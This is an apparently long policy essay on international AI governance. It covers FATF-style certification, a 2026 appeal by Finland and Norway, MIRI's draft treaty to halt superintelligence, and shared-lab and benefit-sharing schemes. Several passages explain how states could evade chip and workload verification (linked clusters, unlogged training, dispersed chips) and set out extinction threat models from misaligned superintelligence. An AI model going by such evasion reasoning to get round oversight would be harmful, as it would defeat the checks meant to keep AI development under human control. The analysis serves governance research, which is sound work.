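FATF's lists seem to change laws. In a 2019 article on blacklists and market enforcement, Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF requires, especially if they were closely tied to international finance. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with FATF's standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

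Estimates of the financial cost of listing disagree. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of tax havens found no consistent effect of blacklisting on banking flows. The two studies cover different countries and lists, and a country is often listed when investors already have other reasons to leave. Listing probably does impose a financial penalty on many developing economies, but the 7.6% figure is too precise to rely on.

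Better laws also don't guarantee better conduct. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common ways certification fails. People can earn the label without doing what it stands for, or they can do what it stands for and the programme still misses its goal. FATF has had at least the first problem. Its own 2022 review found that 52% of assessed countries had the laws needed to identify who really owns a company, but only 9% were doing so effectively.

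Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the same rules from the customer's side in an experiment published as *Global Shell Games* in 2014. Posing as consultants, they emailed about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. An AI agency would need to run similar tests, such as sending test customers to data centres to see whether anyone checks their licences.

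### Who asked for an agency in 2026

The appeal that Finland and Norway launched in September is the nearest that governments have come to asking for such a body. Some accounts describe it as a call to create an international AI agency, but the text asks UN members only to explore an institution. 72news.ru's *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ* and Hindustan Times together name the 20 countries whose leaders signed at the launch:

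- **In Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye.
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

Several of them also belong to rival groups. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined the American-led Pax Silica.

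The two sponsors lean towards different institutions to host the work. Stubb would put it within the UN but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects it merely because it belongs to the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 will take it up, because he considers them more focused (SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* reports both interviews). Each approach has some historical support. Negotiators from 52 governments agreed on the treaty that founded ICAO in little more than a month in 1944, while FATF began as a small G7 project.

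Prominent people in the industry made their own proposals over the summer. Amodei backed a "global standards body", and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis urged Washington to lead work on shared standards for frontier models. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for a new global organisation. None of them signed the leaders' appeal, which was for governments. Their endorsements deserve some caution because, as Chesterman observes, technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

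### The middle powers' market

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed that middle powers, countries with large economies but no leading frontier developer, put pressure on developers without waiting for the US or China to act. Under their plan, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit AI products to their combined market only after mandatory testing and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on red lines before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

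Together these countries produce more than a quarter of the world's output, about as much as the United States. But the coalition doesn't exist yet. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil didn't sign the September appeal at its launch, and only eight of the EU's 27 members did.

A rule on sales also has a limited effect on a race to train models. Suppose a developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the middle powers, and they require 60 days of tests. It can release the model at home on the first day, start training the next one, and begin selling in the middle powers two months later. It would lose about 4% of a year's revenue (a quarter of two months' sales), and its training would not slow down. The tests would still protect users in those countries, and might uncover faults that the developer would then fix everywhere.

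Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the pursuit of leverage and global governance "unrealistic". He would prefer that safety advocates in middle powers work on making AI use go well at home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* treats joint effort as crucial but recommends that it stay modest and preserve choice and bargaining power. Chatham House, a London think tank, instead finds deliberate alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent course for many middle powers. A country that has tied its AI supply to one great power will hesitate to close its market to that power's companies.

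Middle powers may have more influence as auditors of AI than as customers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when the great powers can't verify each other's claims about AI, technically capable countries can gain influence by acting as brokers between them. For example, Washington and Beijing might both trust a test result from Singapore, though neither would trust one from the other.

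### The military exemption

The IAIO would not cover AI built under the direct authority of a state for military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues defend this exclusion by arguing that companies do most frontier development, that arms control takes a long time, and that experience with civilian rules could help later with military ones. They cite an estimate that American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion.

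The exemption is narrower than it looks because it depends on who builds a model, so Claude would remain a civilian product even while soldiers used it. But a government could escape the rules by bringing a project under its defence ministry, and in the race model one exempt rival is enough to undo the benefit of a common minimum. Chip records might show that many processors had gone to a military site, but not how they were used.

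Most governments would probably insist on a military and security exemption anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that such exemptions recur across the countries it studied, and the EU's AI Act has the clearest one.

### Penalising a great power

If the United States lost its certificate, members would have to give up ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with many products built on them. It's hard to imagine them doing so over a failed audit. FATF's record supports this doubt. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the owners of companies, but it has never put the country on a list, though it has grey-listed Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

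Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the nuclear agency does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. They also note that these states share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from smaller actors. The seats and the shared interest might persuade the United States and China to join, but they would do little to make a penalty against either country credible, since both would help decide on it.

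Some Chinese institutions are interested in common standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) calls for a UN-centred system that borrows from other industries. Its contributors included people from Alibaba and Tencent, and one of the project's leaders also co-wrote the IAIO proposal. But the same report criticises export controls and "technological blockades", and Beijing would see the IAIO's penalty in roughly those terms if it were applied to China.

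### Keeping standards current

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. The largest models now use well over a hundred times the 10²⁴ operations in the 2023 example, so many unremarkable models would need a licence. Better algorithms also make it possible to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, a problem that any fixed limit on chips would share. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

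Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO would adjust the threshold and could do so without learning trade secrets. If regulators know how much compute each model used and how well it performed, they can work out how fast methods are improving without seeing the methods. A state could also recommend a standard without revealing the technical reason for it, but other states would then have less reason to agree.

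It would be harder for an IAIO to set standards quickly. ICAO usually takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard that applies, and open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier in May 2026. Cihon and colleagues advise basing AI certification on requirements that stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical requirements as the technology changes. An IAIO could similarly check whether a regulator can stop a release within a day, a test that won't need changing for each new model.

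### The cost to poorer countries

Small states can't easily hire the specialists needed to supervise AI companies. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies for them, leaving the states to impose any penalties, and would help them build their own regulators. Kyrgyzstan's aviation officials received similar help after a 2016 ICAO audit. Experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained them, and other countries donated courses.

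Many states would have little to monitor. The free-market newsletter kolaking cites an Oxford-led study that found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. The IAIO could certify most of the others quickly and cheaply, provided it didn't demand a full licensing system for an industry they don't have.

The trade restrictions could cost countries without frontier AI developers more than the audits would. If Kenya were certified and China stayed outside the scheme, Kenya would have to replace Chinese AI, which is often the cheapest available, with American or European products. Under the proposal, the IAIO or a separate body would share safe AI and its benefits widely, but the proposal doesn't specify who would pay. Without that money, a rule meant to restrain a few rich developers would raise AI prices for these countries.

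## A proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would make companies stop building more capable models, whereas the certification agency would let them continue under common rules. The paper includes a full draft of the treaty, with 15 articles, for a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted it, and the four authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept that the political will doesn't yet exist.

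The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its authors think that present training methods can't reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of unintended goals.

### What the treaty would forbid

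The draft treaty limits compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Its authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

| What a developer wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Train a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report the code and data first, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
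| Train an existing model further, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Keep chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Register them and keep them in a monitored facility |

People could go on using existing models, and a technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

The treaty's cap is low enough that it would ban much ordinary commercial training as well as attempts at superintelligence. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly to allow for future improvements in algorithms.

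### Sixteen chips and a shrinking cap

The limits on chips and on training work together. In practice an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so:

1. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. They need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP.
3. They need a hundred times as long, or about five years, to reach 10²⁴.

The owner of 16 unregistered chips could therefore exceed the reporting threshold in less than three weeks, but would need years to complete a banned run. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and fuller use of the chips. A two-year wait would deter most companies, but perhaps not a patient government.

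A violator could also link ten such sites and reach 10²⁴ in six months. The draft treats linked chips as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that they were linked.

Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the cap. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would become steadily easier to train:

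| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 200 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

After a little more than four years, a developer could train that model without telling anyone. A single invention can also shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

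The technical body could lower the caps, but it would then have to find ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. If these limits slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.3, the hundredfold fall would take about 18 years instead of four. A halt lasting decades thus depends more on the research limits than on the caps.

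The research limits are also the hardest part to check. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is manageable at the leading AI companies, which employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI, and the authors admit that intelligence agencies might miss them.

The draft also has few controls on how people use existing models, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI research. It warns that once models can automate a large part of that research, governments will have to control their use as well as their training. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, a treaty signed now would need stricter controls on use than the draft contains.

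### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

No single method can find every chip and show what it is doing, so the draft combines several:

- **Supply-chain tracking.** Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Their sales records show who bought what. The records exist, but no international register does, and smuggled chips soon drop out of them.
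- **Power and satellite data.** A site with 100,000 H100s draws 70 megawatts before cooling, so it needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as four electric kettles. Intelligence agencies can use these methods now, probably for sites with 10,000 chips or more.
- **On-site inspection.** Inspectors would count chips, check serial numbers and watch the destruction of broken ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Nobody has yet trained a comparable force for data centres or given it the right to enter them.
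- **Workload checks.** These would show whether chips are running an old model or training a new one. They need the most development.
- **Whistleblowers.** Even a secret project needs engineers, suppliers and technicians. The draft would protect those who report violations and offer them asylum. Some countries already protect whistleblowers, but the asylum scheme would be new.

One way to check workloads is to require operators to record what their chips do, then have inspectors rerun a random sample of the work. If 1% of the recorded segments contained banned training, rerunning 300 randomly chosen segments would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the banned ones. The check fails if the operator leaves the banned work out of the record, so inspectors would also need to measure electricity use and network traffic.

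A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so slow connections hinder training but still allow models to be run. The distinction is becoming less clear, because much of the computing in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results, goes into running the model.

Chips that could report or limit their own use would need fewer inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist tampering by a competent government would take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or the chips would have to stay off. In a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on six largely independent methods,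 but say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

Under the paper's timetable, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest would take two years. This timetable contradicts the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

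Even a small error in the chip count would matter. If China has the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates, and inspectors account for 99% of them, 28,000 would be missing. These could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a day and 10²⁶, enough for a frontier model, in just over three months. But a single site with 28,000 chips would draw about 20 megawatts and probably be visible from space. To avoid detection, a violator would have to spread the chips across many sites and train the model across them, using the kind of method whose development the treaty restricts. Although each layer of verification is weak on its own, it makes the others harder to evade.

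### Who could order an inspection or a strike

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory, whereas no single state can stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft partly compensates for this veto by having the two countries monitor each other with their own intelligence services and by giving both everything the technical body learns. In a dispute between them, the formal inspection power would add little.

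The council could punish a violation with tighter monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions. The draft also lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence. These include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, a member must try peaceful measures first. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone.

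The same applies to states that never joined or have left. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Critics can reasonably argue that these clauses could start a war. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but that promise doesn't bind non-members. If a non-member has nuclear weapons, attacking its data centre could be catastrophic, and a threat to do so may not be believable. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. The council would review each strike afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

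Scher and colleagues reply that states would attack a project they considered a mortal threat with or without a treaty, and that written rules make misuse less likely. Abecassis presents the coalition as a defensive alliance between former rivals, like those that enemies have formed before when both faced an urgent threat. Eric Drexler adds in AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that racing could also cause a war. A nuclear power that thought it was losing might set off a weapon high above the ocean to destroy a rival's data centres with an electromagnetic pulse.

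His argument shows that both paths are dangerous, but not that strikes under a treaty would be safer. Drexler prefers to start with smaller steps that require little sacrifice from rivals, such as joint work on verification methods that protect secrets.

### The campaign to prohibit superintelligence

Tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in late 2025 asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He cites two events from 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who warned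 of extinction. Miotti also made the case for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted.

Some legislators have taken up the idea, though none of their proposals binds developers yet. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence at home and require Britain to seek an international ban. Miotti calls it the first of its kind. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation with similar aims.

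Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants each country to act immediately instead of waiting for a treaty. He would have governments license AI systems before development and again before release, and make executives criminally liable for serious harm. They would also bar from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements, and halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

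The campaigners disagree about whether slowing down is enough. Miotti says that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. In July, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a rival plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. The MIRI draft is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Miotti's, since it accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough.

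### Benefits, power and the temptation to cheat

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, accepts that AI needs suitable regulation but rejects his account of the danger. It compares the idea that AI could suddenly become a runaway superintelligence to a familiar science-fiction plot. If that is right, a halt would give up better medicines and faster research for very little benefit.

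Supporters answer that these benefits don't depend on superintelligence. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* notes that AI has already helped diagnose disease and speed up science. Miotti says his group's draft bill would let other AI development continue.

This is only a partial answer, because a law can spare ordinary development only if somebody can tell it apart from dangerous development, and Scher and colleagues say nobody can predict which training run will be dangerous. A ban defined by capability might therefore act too late, while one defined by compute, like theirs, would also stop the next ordinary chatbot and whatever it could have done for its users. They openly accept this drawback, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead.

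According to Marketing AI Institute, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He worries that a ban lasting until somebody has proved it safe would therefore need an official developer, which would put the technology in the hands of governments that already control armies and police.

Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people at a private company could end up in control. But one of their possible conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project, so Ball's prediction is partly right. During the halt, governments would gain powers to monitor researchers and data centres, and an authoritarian state could abuse those powers.

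The most practical objection is that states would have too strong an incentive to cheat, since a secret project stands to gain more as more states stop. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, answers that no state that understood the danger would want to cheat. It points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons on its enemies. This example works against the argument because North Korea did build the weapons, and the treaty has to prevent states from building superintelligence in the first place.

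As with a mutual pause, whether a government would cheat depends largely on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose it values sole control of a safe superintelligence at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, a secret project has an expected value of −10, and it won't cheat even without inspectors. If it puts the risk at 5%, the expected value is 45. If inspectors stop half of all secret projects in time, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed 45 to deter it.

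### How many states a halt needs

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to reach today's frontier. Superintelligence might be much further away, so a two-country halt could gain time even if everyone else refused.

To last longer, the treaty would need to include the countries that control the chip supply, chiefly the Netherlands (lithography machines), South Korea (memory) and Taiwan (processors). China would probably not accept Taiwan as a signatory, so the draft suggests copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors.

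With those countries inside, the coalition could give other states a strong reason to join. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while non-members would normally get none. In Barrett's terms, access to chips would be a members-only benefit. Most members would have no vote, though, because only the Executive Council decides. The draft allows for a larger council, but each new council member would also get a veto.

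If some states refused to join, development would move first to those among them that already had chips. A non-member with 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and an export ban would have little effect until those chips wore out a few years later. The country would also need few researchers. The head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence has said there are fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model. A halt would leave many such researchers looking for work. The draft therefore cites a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs as a model.

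A ban in one country would mostly push the research abroad. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence first and then build a coalition. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner could move the research to California. The country would lose the jobs, and the world would gain little safety unless others followed Britain's example.

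A long halt would also need a very low failure rate, because the treaty fails if superintelligence is built even once. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, survived North Korea's departure. If ten countries could each support a secret project, and each had a 1% chance per year of completing one, the chance that at least one would succeed within 20 years is 87%. If better verification cut each country's yearly chance to 0.1%, the 20-year chance would fall to 18%. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of the draft's authors, says that similar things "have been done before to some extent" but warns against treating the proposal as normal.

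MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China work toward the treaty in stages. They would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips and research in their own countries. Next, they would set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would agree on binding limits and invite other countries to join only after testing verification methods together. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but neither government has agreed to give notice of training runs.

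## Joint laboratories and benefit-sharing bargains

A treaty that halts development would require everyone in the race to give up the benefits of more advanced AI. Other proposals would share those benefits so that losing the race is less damaging. States could run a joint research centre for AI safety, or they could build the most advanced AI together in one project and ban it everywhere else. Alternatively, the countries that control chips and models could give access to others that accept safety rules.

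### A shared safety laboratory

People who call for a "CERN for AI" are referring to the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which 12 countries founded in 1954. Its member countries own it jointly, and each has one vote on its council and pays according to its national income. The laboratory does no military work and publishes its results. A member can leave without much harm, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

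An AI safety centre could copy this structure, but it would have less to offer members. CERN gives physicists an accelerator that no member could easily afford alone, while the most advanced AI models belong to companies that may not let the centre study them. The centre would also struggle to build its own models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing for a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027, not far short of CERN's entire annual budget. Europe's first attempt, RAISE, is much smaller. The European Commission launched this pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million to pool computing, data and researchers for science.

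A centre like this does little to change what a country loses by coming second in the race, because no member gets a share of another's profits or power. It could still produce better safety methods and give rival countries' researchers a reason to work together. Security would be fairly simple as long as the centre published everything and held no dangerous models, but if it did hold them, it would have to give up CERN's openness.

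### One developer for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. They suggest a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in MIRI's draft treaty. Member governments would require cloud companies to refuse larger training runs from anyone else, and would check that other members did the same. *Taking control* (2023) argues that under this cap, the consortium's researchers could study how to control powerful systems without being drawn into a race.

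The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Its first products would be narrow scientific systems, such as ones for medicine, and every member would receive the results.

Security would be closer to a weapons laboratory's than to CERN's. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and each team would see only its own part of the work. Staff who leaked secrets could go to prison, and those who left couldn't do similar work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. They accept that security conflicts with inclusion, so they would invite most countries to join the ban but only a few to take part in the most advanced research.

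A country that left or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them. This penalty would be severe for Kenya but milder for China, which already faces most of these restrictions.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single centre could produce safety research more slowly than many competing ones, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also warn that the centre's success could be dangerous, because if it learned to get the same capability from a smaller model and the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models. The paper doesn't address whether governments would agree to the ban.

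A monopoly would also replace the race between developers with a contest for control of the only one left. Members would have to decide when a model was safe enough and who could use it first, so the division of votes would matter a great deal.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is probably the best precedent for dividing votes in a project like this. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar studied it as a model for AI in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members put in capital and paid for the calls they sent. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the technical information, and the right to own ground stations.

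Votes depended on use, so the United States, the largest user, began with about 60% of them. The rules kept its share to at least 50.5% however many countries joined. For 14 kinds of important decision, however, it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least 4% from Europe. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, which the three non-European allies could supply by themselves. Europe could therefore only delay the United States on these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

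These terms were possible because the United States was so far ahead. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they couldn't. In 1964 they accepted a weak position in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. New terms that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes. By then Intelsat had grown from 11 signatories to about 80, and it had more than 140 members when it became a private company in 2001.

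Forethought presents Intelsat as proof that a multilateral project can build a strategically important technology. Intelsat moved quickly and reached global coverage in 1969. But the United States set it up partly to win a quick victory in the space race. It united allies against the Soviet Union, which set up its own much smaller network in 1971. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading country will share control with its allies, but little evidence about whether it would do so with its main rival.

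Intelsat didn't permanently prevent its members from competing, either. In the early 1970s the United States would launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if its owners agreed not to use it commercially. Although European governments had a stake in the American system, that condition helped persuade them to build their own rocket, Ariane, so that nobody could deny them a launch.

### An Intelsat for AGI

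MacAskill adapted the model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan that he expects to be wrong in many details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield similarly proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies.

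| Shareholder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52%, could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought all 23% open to them, and the rules counted only countries' shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the need for six founders' support would then prevent it from making major decisions alone.

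The plan's physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's parameters and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine. The encryption works best while the model is switched off. A running model has to use its parameters, so the chips in the American data centres would need to keep them hidden from the United States.

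A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that a multinational project could stop the technology from spreading, and thinks this may be enough reason to reject such a project. Nuclear history supports this concern. A. Q. Khan got his centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium together. Splitting a model's parameters wouldn't prevent a similar theft, because Khan took knowledge of how to build the machines.

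The project would also speed up AI at first. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to create a lead large enough to allow pauses later. If China stayed outside, it would see its strongest competitors merge and accelerate, and might reasonably conclude that they were racing.

### Chips in return for rules

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would leave development to private companies. Members would make three promises:

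1. They would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards.
2. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
3. Together they would keep high-risk AI, and the chips needed to make it, away from countries outside the agreement.

The name of O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal recalls Atoms for Peace. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they control most of the chip supply. Members would negotiate standards and write them into their own laws, and experts from a central organisation and from other members would check that they had done so. The scheme resembles the certification agency described earlier, except that rich members would have to help poor ones. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in saying what they need, which could be cheap access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity,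 training or cash.

A government that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips and models. How much this hurt would depend on what it had already received. Two countries might each be due help worth 100 over five years, one as an online service worth 20 a year and the other as chips delivered on the first day. If both leave after a year, the first loses 80 and the second keeps everything. O'Keefe warns that a member could leave with its share of the chips or models.

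He also doubts that the scheme would hold if governments began building frontier AI themselves, since they regulate companies more willingly than their own armies. If China learned to make enough good chips, it could supply countries that the agreement excluded, and he thinks the scheme would then be much weaker unless China were a member.

### Services, computing, models and money

Proposals to share the benefits of AI often don't specify what recipients would get. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between resources for making AI, access to finished systems, and money. The risks of racing and misuse also depend on whether the supplier can withdraw what it has shared.

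| Form of sharing | What the supplier can do after a quarrel | New frontier competitors | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished services | Cut them off at once | Few | The supplier can block requests and ban users |
| Rented computing | Cut it off at once | Possible, with skilled staff | The supplier can watch for large training runs |
| Chips the recipient owns | Stop further deliveries | More likely | Hard to monitor from abroad |
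| Model parameters | Nothing | Possible, because others can build on them | Users can strip out the safeguards |
| Money | Stop further payments | Only if the recipient spends it on AI | Little direct effect |

Finished services are the safest for the supplier, but many people in poor countries can't use them. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries are online. According to Dennis and colleagues, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription in early 2025 cost at least a fifth of average income in those countries. Chips are also of little use to a country without the engineers, data and electricity to run them. Most recipients lack these, so they are unlikely to become frontier competitors soon. The exceptions are countries that already have nearly everything except chips, and those are the ones a leader would least want to supply.

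Money suits the widest range of needs. A country worried about job losses, for example, could spend it directly on workers who lose their jobs. But money wouldn't reassure a government that fears a foreign army with better AI. Computing power or a model's parameters would do more to calm that fear, though they would also make the recipient better able to compete.

Sharing tools that detect cyberattacks or new diseases avoids most of this conflict, because these threats cross borders and the tools therefore protect the giver as well as the receiver. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space, despite very little trust between them. Some cyber tools could also help attackers, so a supplier would still have to choose carefully which ones to share.

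### What has been paid for so far

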